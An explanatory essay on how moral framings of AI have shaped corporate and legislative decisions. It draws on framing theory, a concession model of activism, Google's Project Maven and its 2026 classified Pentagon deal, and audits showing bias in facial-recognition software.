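# How public moral framings of AI have changed the decisions of companies and legislatures

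## What a moral framing is and how it can change a decision

Companies and governments decide whether to build, buy, sell or ban artificial intelligence (AI) for particular uses. Since 2018, employees, customers, civil-rights groups, parents and residents have tried to change some of these decisions by arguing that a use of AI is morally wrong, not just costly or unreliable. Their results have varied widely. In April 2018, about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter saying the company should not be "in the business of war". *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) records that Google announced in June that it would not renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google employees sent a similar letter in 2026, but no contract ended.

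### Frames

*Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more noticeable, so as to promote a definition of the problem, an account of its causes, a moral judgement or a remedy. In Entman's example, American reporters during the cold war treated certain civil wars abroad as problems, named communist rebels as the cause, judged the rebels to be atheistic aggressors, and recommended American support for the other side. A frame need not contain all four elements.

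A moral framing presents a decision as right or wrong, and this affects the remedy people seek. An engineer who objects to a targeting system because it mistakes trucks for tanks is raising a question of quality, which a more accurate system would answer. Greater accuracy would not answer the moral objection that no machine should decide whom to kill. Campaigners who start from that objection will usually end up asking someone to stop building or using such systems.

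Presentation alone can change what people choose. Entman describes an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the safer programme was described as saving 200 people, 72 percent preferred it to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same programme was described as letting 400 people die, 22 percent preferred it. Polling on AIDS comes closer to a moral dispute. A majority supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. But these were survey respondents who had heard one version at a time, whereas a chief executive or a committee chair hears several. Opponents of a campaign offer a counter-framing, a rival presentation of the same issue, and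 in disputes over AI the usual ones are national security and a race with China.

In 1988, the sociologists David Snow and Robert Benford proposed three things that activists in a protest movement must do with a frame before people will act on it. Activists have to say what is wrong and who is to blame, propose a remedy, and give people a reason to act, because people can agree about a problem and its remedy and still do nothing. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) reviews the research that followed.

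In April 2018, fifty researchers announced a boycott of the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), a South Korean university. They believed that one of its centres was working with the arms company Hanwha Systems on weapons that select and kill targets without a human decision. They held the university responsible and asked it to assure them that it would do no such work. Each signatory could act at once by refusing to collaborate with any part of the university. KAIST soon clarified that it would not work on autonomous weapons.

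Other movements have had trouble with one or another of these tasks. In the 1980s, American groups campaigning for nuclear disarmament disagreed over whether to blame the defence industry, runaway technology, capitalism, the United States or the Soviet Union. Dutch farmers in a later study blamed the European Union for their troubles but directed their anger at the Dutch government. Efforts to motivate people can also backfire. Activists who emphasised how severe and urgent the nuclear threat was began to feel less able to do anything about it, and kept going by appealing to duty instead.

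How much a good frame helps a group win is far less certain. Benford and Snow could point to only one systematic study of the question, in which Daniel Cress and Snow followed 15 organisations of homeless people in eight American cities. They found six combinations of conditions that led to some success. A clear diagnosis or remedy appeared in the most combinations, and no other condition appeared in more than three. But fifteen groups is a small sample, and good organisation may explain both the clear arguments and the good results.

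### How companies weigh pressure

No court or statute obliged KAIST to answer the researchers. Baron (2003), in *Private Politics*, gave that name to conflicts like this one, which the parties fight and settle without relying on lawmaking or the courts. Activists often choose this route because those are slow. Michael Brune, who ran the environmental group Rainforest Action Network, said companies were "more responsive to public opinion than certain legislatures were".

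Baron and Diermeier (2005), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, turn such a campaign into a simple model. An activist makes a demand, promises a reward if the company meets it (public praise, say, or a promise to leave the company alone) and threatens harm if the company refuses. Let π(x₀) be the company's profit under its current practices, π(x₁) its lower profit if it meets the demand, r the reward and h the harm. The company concedes only if

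π(x₁) + r ≥ π(x₀) − h

Put another way, the harm avoided plus the reward must at least equal the profit given up. For contested uses of AI it helps to break both sides into parts. Leaving aside the reward, which activists generally find expensive to supply, a company concedes when

S + C + G > F + W + T

The left side shows the expected losses from resisting: S from staff who resign or refuse the work, C from customers who leave, and G from lawsuits and new laws. Each is the probability of the loss multiplied by its size. The right side shows the costs of conceding: F is the lost revenue, W is the cost of switching to another product or plan, and T is the cost of retaliation by others, such as a government that punishes a supplier for saying no. A group has leverage when it can withhold something that makes the left side large, such as labour, purchases, votes, land or permission.

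As a hypothetical example of the rule, suppose a contract brings $10 million in profit, and managers see a one-in-ten chance that keeping it will drive away engineers at a cost of $60 million. The expected loss is $6 million, so they keep the contract. If a campaign raises the chance to one in four, the expected loss rises to $15 million, and they drop it. Had the contract been worth $50 million, the same campaign would not have changed their decision, even if it persuaded the engineers just as much. A counter-framing can change either side of the inequality. An appeal to national security may reassure staff, which lowers S, or lead officials to see a refusal as disloyal, which raises T.

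Two further results of the model bear on AI. First, a company that concedes alone earns less than otherwise identical rivals, so it has a reason to want them bound too. After Citigroup gave in to the Rainforest Action Network over its lending, its chief executive, Charles Prince, offered to call Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase and urge them to follow. Second, the more likely a company is to yield, the more activists will demand of it, so managers who expect a string of campaigns may refuse one they could settle cheaply. The model leaves out persuasion. It allows for a company that refuses on principle, whatever the price, but not for managers who come to think the campaigners are right.

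The best figures on how often companies give way come from boycotts. *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) examined boycotts that major American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott drew heavy media attention, especially if their reputation had already declined. A follow-up, *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011), covers 133 boycotts against 189 corporate targets and cites estimates that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts win some concession. It also compares each target's share price with the price that its earlier performance and the wider market would predict. According to the Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011), shares fell by an average of half a percent after the announcement and by 0.7 percent for each day of national coverage.

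Lost sales seem to matter less to companies than bad publicity. In *Do Boycotts Work?* (Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, 2017), King explained that the typical boycott has little effect on revenue because people buy out of habit and boycotters often were never customers. Media coverage is correlated with concessions, but a serious grievance could lead to both by attracting reporters and worrying managers. King also suspected that boycotts had become so common by 2017 that companies might do better to wait them out.

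*Going Head to Head* (Baron 2003) describes two cases that show the role of the moral argument itself. In 1995 Shell planned to sink a disused oil-storage platform, the Brent Spar, in the North Sea. Shell Germany's chairman cited studies that favoured deep-sea disposal on environmental grounds. A Greenpeace campaigner replied that an ordinary German who drops a can in a lake gets a fine. Sales at Shell's German stations fell by 20 to 30 percent, and the company abandoned the plan. In 1982 the civil-rights leader Jesse Jackson threatened the brewer Anheuser-Busch with a boycott over its treatment of Black Americans. The threat was similar in kind, since beer is as easy to replace as petrol, and the moral claim was strong. But the accusation did not hold up. Minorities made up 18 percent of the company's employees, it had good relations with Black leaders in its home city, and it sent a Black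 vice president to present its record to the press wherever Jackson spoke. Jackson backed down the following year.

### Why legislators are a different case

A legislator who resists a campaign risks losing votes, and how many depends first on salience, meaning how high the public ranks the issue among its concerns. A voter may agree with the campaigners completely but vote based on food prices. Legislators also need a coalition. Political scientists call those whose agreement a change requires "veto players", and change becomes harder as their number grows and their positions move apart. A company may have one management team to convince, while a national law commonly needs committees, a majority in each chamber and an executive's signature, and industry can lobby at every stage. Paul Gilding, a former head of Greenpeace, complained that lobbying government "takes forever and can easily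 be counter-lobbied by corporations".

Finally, a bill's chances depend on what it costs and whom it hurts. A bill that costs the treasury little and hurts no well-organised interest can pass with modest public support, while one that threatens a large local employer needs much more. A city council that bans a tool its own departments barely use gives up little, even if the moral language around the ban is strong.

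A law that is hard to pass is also hard to repeal, because repeal needs the same agreements again, whereas company managers can undo a voluntary promise in one meeting. Campaigners can therefore expect to win concessions from companies more often but to keep those from legislatures longer. The prospect of a law also influences companies, because it is one of the losses, G, that a company counts when it decides whether to resist.

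### Telling whether a framing made the difference

A decision can follow a campaign without being caused by it. To judge whether the campaign mattered, it helps to check the order of events, the reasons people gave at the time, what the decision-makers gave up, and whether the decision lasted.

The order of events is the easiest to establish. If a company had already decided to leave a business, a later protest did not cause that decision. But a company can respond to pressure before outsiders see any. The American hardware chain Lowe's agreed to stop selling wood from old-growth forests before the Rainforest Action Network had run any advertisements against it. The group had already won the same promise from Home Depot, Lowe's larger rival.

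Evidence about why a decision was made is more reliable the closer it is to the decision and the less its author expected outsiders to read it. Managers have reason to present a forced retreat as a matter of principle, and to deny that protest moved them, since admitting it invites more protest. Internal emails and leaked minutes are therefore better evidence than press releases. But public statements can also be useful, as in Shell's case. The chairman of Shell Germany was still defending disposal at sea on its merits as the boycott grew, which suggests that the company gave in because it was losing business, without accepting the protesters' argument.

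A decision is stronger evidence that a moral framing had an effect when it requires an organization to give something up. The copy-shop chain Kinko's quickly agreed to stop buying products made from old-growth timber after concluding that the demand matched its own environmental policies. If KAIST never meant to build autonomous weapons, its assurance required no change in its plans, and the boycott changed a public statement at most. Campaigners can still use such statements to press for action later. The oil company BP had advertised itself as environmentally responsible, and a Greenpeace campaigner said that this gave the group the "impetus to push them to fulfill the implicit promises". In 2002 BP withdrew from the lobby seeking to open an Arctic wildlife refuge to drilling.

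How long a company keeps to its new decision distinguishes a change in its managers' moral views from a change in their financial calculation. The concession rule predicts that the company will return to its old decision if staff become easier to replace or the forgone contract grows, and such a reversal does not prove that the campaign had no effect initially. A company whose managers had come to share the moral judgement should keep to the new decision for longer and give up more money to do so.

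These checks apply to a single case, but there is also a selection problem across many cases. As Baron put it, "The boycotts we remember are generally the ones that worked." Baron expected that data on every attempt would show that most had failed. Benford (1997), in *An Insider's Critique of the Social Movement Framing Perspective*, found the same fault in research on framing, including Benford's own field of protest studies. Scholars started from successful mobilisations, worked backward to the words activists had used, and inferred that the words had caused the success. Studies of frames that failed to mobilise anyone were missing. King's sample has a milder version of the problem because it includes only boycotts that a national newspaper reported, so the success rate among all boycotts is probably below a quarter.

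Counts of victories also miss some influence. Many companies change a practice early to avoid becoming a target. Baron compares this to the presidential veto, which shapes bills that the president never has to reject. If managers quietly decline an AI contract because they foresee a protest, nobody records a victory. Petitions that executives ignore are likewise missing from lists of defeats. A fair count would have to start from the contested systems or the letters sent and follow each one to its outcome.

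## Employees who refuse: Google and military work, 2018 to 2026

Employees' leverage is their labour, the S in the concession rule. Comparing the Google staff campaign that succeeded in 2018 with the one that failed in 2026 helps show what makes the threat of withdrawing that labour large or small.

### Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded more video than human analysts could watch. Conger and Cameron reported in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* that machine-learning software would pick out vehicles and other objects in the footage, in as many as 38 categories, and let the military follow individuals as they came and went. Google supplied programming tools from TensorFlow, its open-source machine-learning library. A company spokesperson said the software flagged images for human review and was "for non-offensive uses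 only".

Staff had grounds to doubt this. The military had reportedly been using Maven against the Islamic State since December 2017, and the Pentagon had asked bidders for software that would help analysts direct bombing strikes. A person may decide to bomb a truck because a program labelled it, and much of the argument inside Google was about how much responsibility the people who wrote the software bore for that decision.

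Google won the drone AI contract in September 2017 and kept it quiet. The contract ran through another firm, ECS Federal, and its terms blocked press releases unless both sides agreed. In emails from that month, published in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist at Google Cloud, called the subject "red meat to the media" and urged colleagues to protect the company's image as a maker of "Humanistic AI". Aileen Black, who sold to the defence department, warned that the news "will eventually get out". The emails were internal and predate any protest, so they are good evidence that managers worried about bad publicity from the start.

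The news spread on an internal mailing list, and Gizmodo published it a week later, in March 2018. Employees then wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking Google to cancel the contract and swear off "warfare technology". Fortune reported more than 3,000 signatures in mid-April, and its article *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) gave more than 4,000 at the start of June. The signatories argued on moral grounds that Google should not be in the business of war, and added the commercial argument that the contract put the company's reputation at risk.

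At a staff meeting in April, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, responded that the company was drafting ethical principles, apologised for having signed the contract without any, and promised to take on no more such work until they existed. The protest continued. Most reports put the number of employees who resigned over Maven at about a dozen, although Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, wrote of "dozens".

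More than 700 academics joined the protest, signing a letter that asked Google to end the contract, commit never to develop military technology, and bar military use of the personal data it held. They wrote of "a dangerous alliance" between an industry holding data on people across the globe and one country's military (quoted in Fortune 2018). Workers at several companies circulated a broader petition aimed at Google, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon.

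On 1 June Greene told the cloud division that Google would finish the contract, which ran to March 2019, and that there would be "no follow-on to Maven". The Intercept reported the same day that the company had not promised to refuse other military contracts involving AI.

Google published the principles on 7 June, listing four kinds of AI it would not build: technologies likely to cause overall harm; weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people or directly help injure them; surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms"; and anything whose purpose violates international law and human rights. It said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

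Nothing in this list clearly covered Maven. The main purpose of software that labels objects for an analyst is not to injure people, though one could argue that it directly helps to do so. Kelleher pointed out at the time that Google had not specified which weapons counted or whose norms applied. A less noticed passage in the document drew a distinction that mattered a great deal in 2026. In borderline cases, Google would consider, among other factors, whether it was "providing general-purpose tools, integrating tools for customers, or developing custom solutions".

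### What Google gave up

Greene told staff that the Maven contract was worth "only" $9 million. Black's emails put the whole deal at $25 million to $30 million, with $15 million going to Google over 18 months, and forecast that spending would grow to $250 million a year. Black also described Maven as "directly related" to the military's plans to move to cloud computing. The largest contract under those plans, the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), was worth $10 billion over ten years. The forecast was of revenue rather than profit, and it came from a sales team, which had reason to be optimistic.

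Because Google served out the contract, it kept the first $15 million and gave up only the work that might have followed. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of the revenue would have been profit, that the work would have lasted five years at the forecast rate, and that the forecast had an even chance of coming true. The forgone profit, F, is then

0.5 × 5 × 0.2 × $250 million = $125 million

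If losing a machine-learning engineer also cost Google $2 million in recruitment and delayed products, a dozen resignations would cost $24 million, far less than F. But managers had to consider further resignations, and 63 of them, fewer than 2 percent of the 4,000 who signed, would have cost more than the contract was worth. At $500,000 per engineer, the threshold would rise to 250, still just one signatory in sixteen. The margin, the odds and the cost per engineer are all assumptions, and only the $250 million comes from Google, but conceding looks cheap over a wide range of assumptions. Google also had little else to lose by conceding, since the contract had an end date and no official had threatened to punish the company for leaving.

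The order of events, the private emails and the money at stake all support the view that the protest ended Google's part in Maven. Greene gave staff a different account, saying that "this was an 18-month contract" and that it would end on schedule. If Google had never meant to continue, the protest changed nothing. But Black's forecast shows that the sales team expected the work to grow, and Greene's own division was pursuing JEDI at the time.

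Project Maven continued after Google withdrew. In 2019 Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told staff by email that another technology company would take over the image-recognition work and would run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud service. The Intercept, which obtained the email, reported that Google's internal ethics review had approved the new supplier. That July, some employees told The Intercept (2019) that Google was still helping to bring advanced AI to the Pentagon and the police indirectly, by supporting other firms instead of taking controversial contracts itself.

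### The return to military work

Google returned to Pentagon work in stages. In December 2022 it won a share of a $9 billion military cloud contract. The 2018 principles were still in force and did not forbid it. The Next Web reports that Google followed in December 2025 with a Pentagon chatbot built on Gemini, its main family of AI models. It also reports that Google added Gemini agents for three million military and civilian staff in March 2026 and expanded to classified networks that April.

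Google staff objected most often to Project Nimbus, the contract under which Google provides cloud and AI services to the Israeli government. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 employees after protests over its ties to Israel. Pichai then told staff in a memo that "This is a business" and not a place "to fight over disruptive issues or debate politics", according to Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*. In 2018, by contrast, Greene had apologised to protesters. In May 2024, 200 people at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, signed a letter urging Google to drop its military contracts, but Google kept them. The signatories made up about 5 percent of the laboratory's staff, according to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*.

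On 4 February 2025 Google removed its promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the change came a few weeks after Pichai had attended President Trump's inauguration. In *Responsible AI*, the post announcing the change, Google justified it by saying that AI had grown from a niche research subject into a general-purpose technology that billions of people used, and that "a global competition" for leadership in AI was under way in a more complex world. It argued that democracies should lead, and that companies that share their values should work with governments to build AI that "supports national security". This is the standard national security counter-framing, which replaces the question of whether a use is wrong with the question of who will win if the company abstains.

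Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made the argument at more length in an interview quoted in Turner (2026), *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. He said that the world had become much more dangerous and that nobody could take the victory of democratic values for granted. Working with governments also opened the way to regulated fields such as health care and banking, he said. He insisted that "Nothing's changed about our principles", because the fundamental test had always been whether benefits substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

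Google's 2018 AI principles did call for weighing benefits against risks, both in the first general objective and in the entry on technologies likely to cause overall harm. But they separately listed weapons and abusive surveillance as things Google would not build, whatever the benefits. In 2025 Google dropped those prohibitions and kept the weighing. Alex Turner, a research scientist who had worked under Demis Hassabis, objects that people commit to principles in advance so as not to be talked out of them later.

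Turner also reports Hassabis's reply. Hassabis thinks that people who write bright-line rules years ahead will probably draw the lines in the wrong places, and that a governance board would probably fail "when it came to the crunch". He thinks it is better to earn trust inside the company and take part in decisions when they come. Turner answers that someone in that position faces the same crunch with worse incentives, including company shares and loyalty to colleagues. The contract that Google signed in 2026 was a test of this disagreement.

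### The classified deal of April 2026

According to Turner, the Pentagon told its AI suppliers in January 2026 that they had 180 days to accept contracts for "any lawful use". Google's rival Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then declared it a "supply chain risk" and told military contractors to stop using its products.

Turner tried to stop Google from signing similar terms, and few employees have published so detailed an account of such an attempt. It is a partisan account by someone who lost and resigned, and it describes private conversations without quoting them. He thought executives had learned to withstand petitions and sit-ins and would not care if a hundred ordinary research engineers quit, but that a few people were very hard to replace. He chose to focus on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 never to support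 lethal autonomous weapons.

About 250 employees signed Turner's petition to Dean within a day or two. In March Dean and other Google staff signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic. Turner then wrote a 25-page proposal that would have let Google sell to the military on two conditions. Humans would have to control each decision to use force, and the military could not use Google's AI to turn bulk data into profiles of people it was not already investigating. A review body under the chief scientist would advise on contracts, and a yearly report to AI staff would list any decisions to overrule it. Turner discussed the proposal with Dean and sent it on 1 April to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They had not given him an evaluation by the time Google signed. Senior managers had assured him for weeks that the company would not accept such a deal.

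In a public letter on 27 April 2026, more than 600 employees asked Pichai to refuse any classified work. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported that over 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents were among them. Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. the same day, according to a person quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The 2018 protesters, by contrast, had opposed a contract with most of a year left to run.

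The contract allows the Pentagon to use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". It includes a statement that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google cannot veto lawful operations and must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Lawyers and policy researchers interviewed in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) thought the terms were weaker than those OpenAI had accepted. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, read them as leaving the government free to do whatever the law allows. The law permits agencies to buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI, so the contract could allow much of what staff feared.

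Google told employees in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military. Management also told staff that giving the Pentagon access to commercial models on industry-standard terms was a responsible way to support national security. A spokesperson told Reuters that the company still opposed using AI for mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*.

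The protest continued after the signing. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the letter had about a thousand signatures by early May. Turner left, and René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security, announced his resignation in June. The headline of Collins (2026), *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, repeats his complaint. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher who had called himself "incredibly ashamed" in April, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, resigned in October.

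Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, resigned the same month. She told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that she could not keep working for a company that was going to help kill people, and she cited its contracts with Israel as well as the Pentagon. She had stopped working the day after the deal became public, using sick leave and holiday. The BBC found others who had left or were leaving, according to an extract in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). Google told the BBC that it reviews every public-sector contract against its AI principles, and it kept the deal.

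### Why the second campaign failed

Current and former employees most often blame the job market. A former engineer who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened staff, and that companies now believed AI might replace engineers. A DeepMind employee told the BBC that people at the start of their careers could replace those who left. The resignation counts are consistent with this explanation. About a dozen people resigned within three months in 2018, while press reports of the six months after April 2026 name only four. But the job market cannot be the only cause, because the people who build frontier models remained scarce, and Turner's plan depended on their scarcity.

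The same rough arithmetic shows why he looked for a few stars. The $9 billion cloud contract is a reasonable measure of the business Google risked by angering the Pentagon. If Google received a quarter of that, and a fifth of its share was profit, it had $450 million at risk. If each engineer was worth $2 million, 225 would have had to leave, more than one in five of the thousand who signed, compared with fewer than one in fifty in 2018. If star researchers are worth $20 million each, 23 departures would be enough. These values are also invented, but they show how the same threat could succeed in one year and fail in another even if staff cared just as much.

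Turner believes that Dean alone could have stopped the deal. He infers that Dean did not threaten to leave, because such a threat would have won at least some binding limits and the contract contains none. But Dean might have made the threat and failed, or decided that it would fail. Turner declines to describe what Dean told him at lunch, so outsiders don't know whether Dean made the threat.

Google also made organising harder. The former engineer told Nolan that after Maven the company shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and the DeepMind researcher said some colleagues had never heard of the letter. In 2018, news of Maven had spread by mailing list. Liguori told the BBC that her contract forbade her to criticise Google for the rest of her life, and that colleagues feared retaliation. Google says it has strict policies against retaliation and channels for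 raising concerns. Still, Turner gathered his 250 signatures in a day or two, partly by noting who had reacted with a heart to his posts in a DeepMind discussion channel. A thousand people signed the later letter despite the restrictions. Secrecy probably hindered organising more than the loss of forums did, because Google never announced the deal internally and staff could not organise against terms they had not seen.

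Another explanation is that rivals had already signed. OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms before Google did, and on 1 May the Pentagon named Google as one of eight companies in its agreements on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Managers could say that a refusal would change nothing, as they could have in 2018, when Amazon was also competing for Maven and already ran some of its workloads. But by 2026 an engineer who wanted to leave on principle had fewer places to go, because most large AI companies were selling to the Pentagon on the same terms and few remained where the objection would not apply.

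Fear of the government is the hardest explanation to test from outside. The Pentagon had just punished Anthropic for refusing, which raised T, the cost of retaliation, far above its 2018 level. Turner had warned colleagues that Google's government contracts and antitrust cases left it exposed. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, has guessed that Google removed its weapons pledge out of fear of the Trump administration, but he admitted that he had no inside information. No leaked email or minutes show executives weighing this risk. Fear of retaliation may have decided the terms of the 2026 deal, but Google had started returning to military work before the Pentagon turned on Anthropic. It took its share of the $9 billion contract in 2022, under a different president, and dropped its pledge a year before the Pentagon acted.

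In March 2026 the New York Times reported, in a passage that Turner quotes, that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had given up the Maven contract in 2018 under staff pressure. Google employees added to these doubts by signing the legal brief for Anthropic.

The difference between the products may matter most. Maven was a custom project with its own engineers, an identifiable use and an end date, while Gemini is a single set of models that Google sells to everyone. An engineer in 2018 could refuse to work on drone footage and work on something else at Google. An engineer who objects to the Pentagon's use of Gemini has to stop improving Gemini, which for many people at DeepMind means leaving. It is also harder for a campaign to point to a specific harm when the military's uses are classified. Turner suspects that the military runs the models on its own secure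 servers, out of Google's sight. If so, staff will never learn whether their work contributed to a particular strike.

Google's conduct that winter supports this explanation. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, after its entry had advanced. Google's official reason was a lack of resources, but Bloomberg, which Turner quotes, saw records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Google thus turned down a purpose-built military system two months before it signed the classified deal, when the labour market was the same and the forums were also closed. The comparison is imperfect, because the contest was a smaller prize and the Pentagon had not yet carried out its threat against Anthropic. But the withdrawal fits the rule in Google's 2018 principles, kept in 2025, that treats custom work more strictly than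 general-purpose tools.

Staff at DeepMind have since sought leverage that does not depend on resigning. On 12 November 2026 two British unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body for union recognition disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays a report in WIRED, put the number of eligible staff at about 1,000. Google replied that it had acted in good faith throughout. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, wrote on 1 December that a vote was near and would cover 1,200 people. Organisers told her that they wanted a contractual right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, including technology that lets armies automate killing. Such a right would have suited Maven, where an engineer could have used it and kept the job, but it would be much harder to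 apply to Gemini, which has no separate military team to refuse to join.

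## Facial recognition: measured bias, paused sales and city bans

In June 2018, two months after Google's staff protested against Project Maven, Amazon employees wrote to their chief executive, Jeff Bezos. They objected to helping people who "monitor and oppress marginalized populations", and asked him to stop selling Amazon's face-matching software, Rekognition, to the police. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was already campaigning against the product. In the same week, it delivered a petition with more than 150,000 signatures and a letter from nearly 70 organisations, and 19 investor groups made the same demand (ACLU, 2018). Amazon kept selling Rekognition to the police for two more years. By the time it stopped, researchers had measured how often such software made mistakes and whose faces it got wrong.

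### How a face search goes wrong

Face-matching software turns each photograph of a face into a list of numbers, and two photographs of the same person usually produce similar lists. The software scores how similar two lists are. At a passport gate, it compares one face with one document. A police search is harder because the software compares a face, for example from a shop's security video, with every photograph in a database and returns the most likely matches.

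The operator sets a threshold score, below which the software reports no match. If photographs of two different people score above it, the result is a false match, and officers may visit the wrong person. If two photographs of the same person score below it, the software misses a real match. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases missed ones, so detectives who want leads have a reason to set it low. If the software is worse at telling Black women's faces apart than white men's, Black women will face more false matches at the same threshold.

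### From an error rate to a moral claim

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research tested a simpler kind of software, which classifies people in photographs as male or female. They tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ in April and May 2017.

Existing sets of test photographs were a poor guide, because most of the people in them had light skin. In one widely used set, women with darker skin made up only 4.4 percent. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled where each face belonged on a six-point scale of skin type, and the researchers grouped the three lighter types together and the three darker ones together. These are the percentages of faces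 that each product labelled with the wrong sex:

| Product | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Random guessing would be wrong half the time, so an error rate of a third is very poor. Women with darker skin made up 21 percent of the faces and between 61 and 72 percent of the errors. The European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the difference, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the South African portraits, which were good photographs and covered the widest range of skin types. Microsoft's product made no errors there on men or lighter-skinned women, but it got 24 percent of darker-skinned women wrong. Buolamwini and Gebru warned that skin colour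 might not be the direct cause, because it may go along with face shapes, or ways of looking male or female, that were rare in the companies' training photographs.

"Gender Shades" found that IBM's product for classifying faces by gender was 88 percent accurate overall but failed women with darker skin more than a hundred times as often as men with lighter skin. Most people already think it wrong to treat someone worse because of race or sex, so campaigners did not have to persuade them of that. The study attributed the gap to unrepresentative photographs and companies that had not checked, and recommended better data and published results for each group.

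Buolamwini and Gebru linked their result to policing, noting that police face databases included at least 117 million Americans and that officers were more likely to stop African Americans and run searches on their faces. But software that misjudges a person's sex will not necessarily mistake that person for a suspect, so in 2018 the link between the two errors was an inference. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) provided better evidence in 2019, when it tested 189 algorithms on matching faces. In one-to-one comparisons, they falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces, depending on the algorithm.

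The three companies received the results in December 2017, two months before publication, and all had responded with new versions by the following August. When researchers repeated the test that month, the gap in error rates between the best-served and worst-served groups had fallen from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5 for Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. The repeat also tested products from Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos, which had not been in the original study. Amazon's misclassified 31 percent of darker women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5 percent, while neither made any errors on lighter men.

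This pattern suggests that naming companies in public made them fix their products. *Saving Face* (2020), a later audit, supports this. In it, Clarifai, the only company whose gender classifier had not been publicly audited before, had notably larger gaps between groups than its competitors. But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too. The named companies may also have tuned their products to the kind of photograph used in the test.

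### The test on Congress

The ACLU tested Amazon's face-matching software, Rekognition, on members of Congress, who could pass laws about it. Snow (2018), in *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*, reports that the group spent $12.33 to search 25,000 public arrest photographs for every member of the House and Senate, using Amazon's default settings. The software wrongly matched 28 members with people who had been arrested.

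Nearly 40 percent of the false matches were of people of colour, who made up 20 percent of Congress. The software therefore wrongly flagged about one in ten members of colour and one in 25 white members. Only about 11 members of colour were wrongly flagged, so the difference could be luck, but if race made no difference, chance would produce a result at least that lopsided in only about 1.5 percent of such tests.

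The ACLU's figures also show why large databases are risky. The software made 535 × 25,000 comparisons, about 13.4 million, and 28 false matches in that many is an error rate, f, of roughly two in a million. If errors are independent, the chance that a search of N photographs will wrongly flag someone who is not in the database is

1 − (1 − f)^N

With 25,000 photographs, this comes to about 5 percent, or one in 19 members of Congress. With a million photographs and the same threshold, it would be 88 percent.

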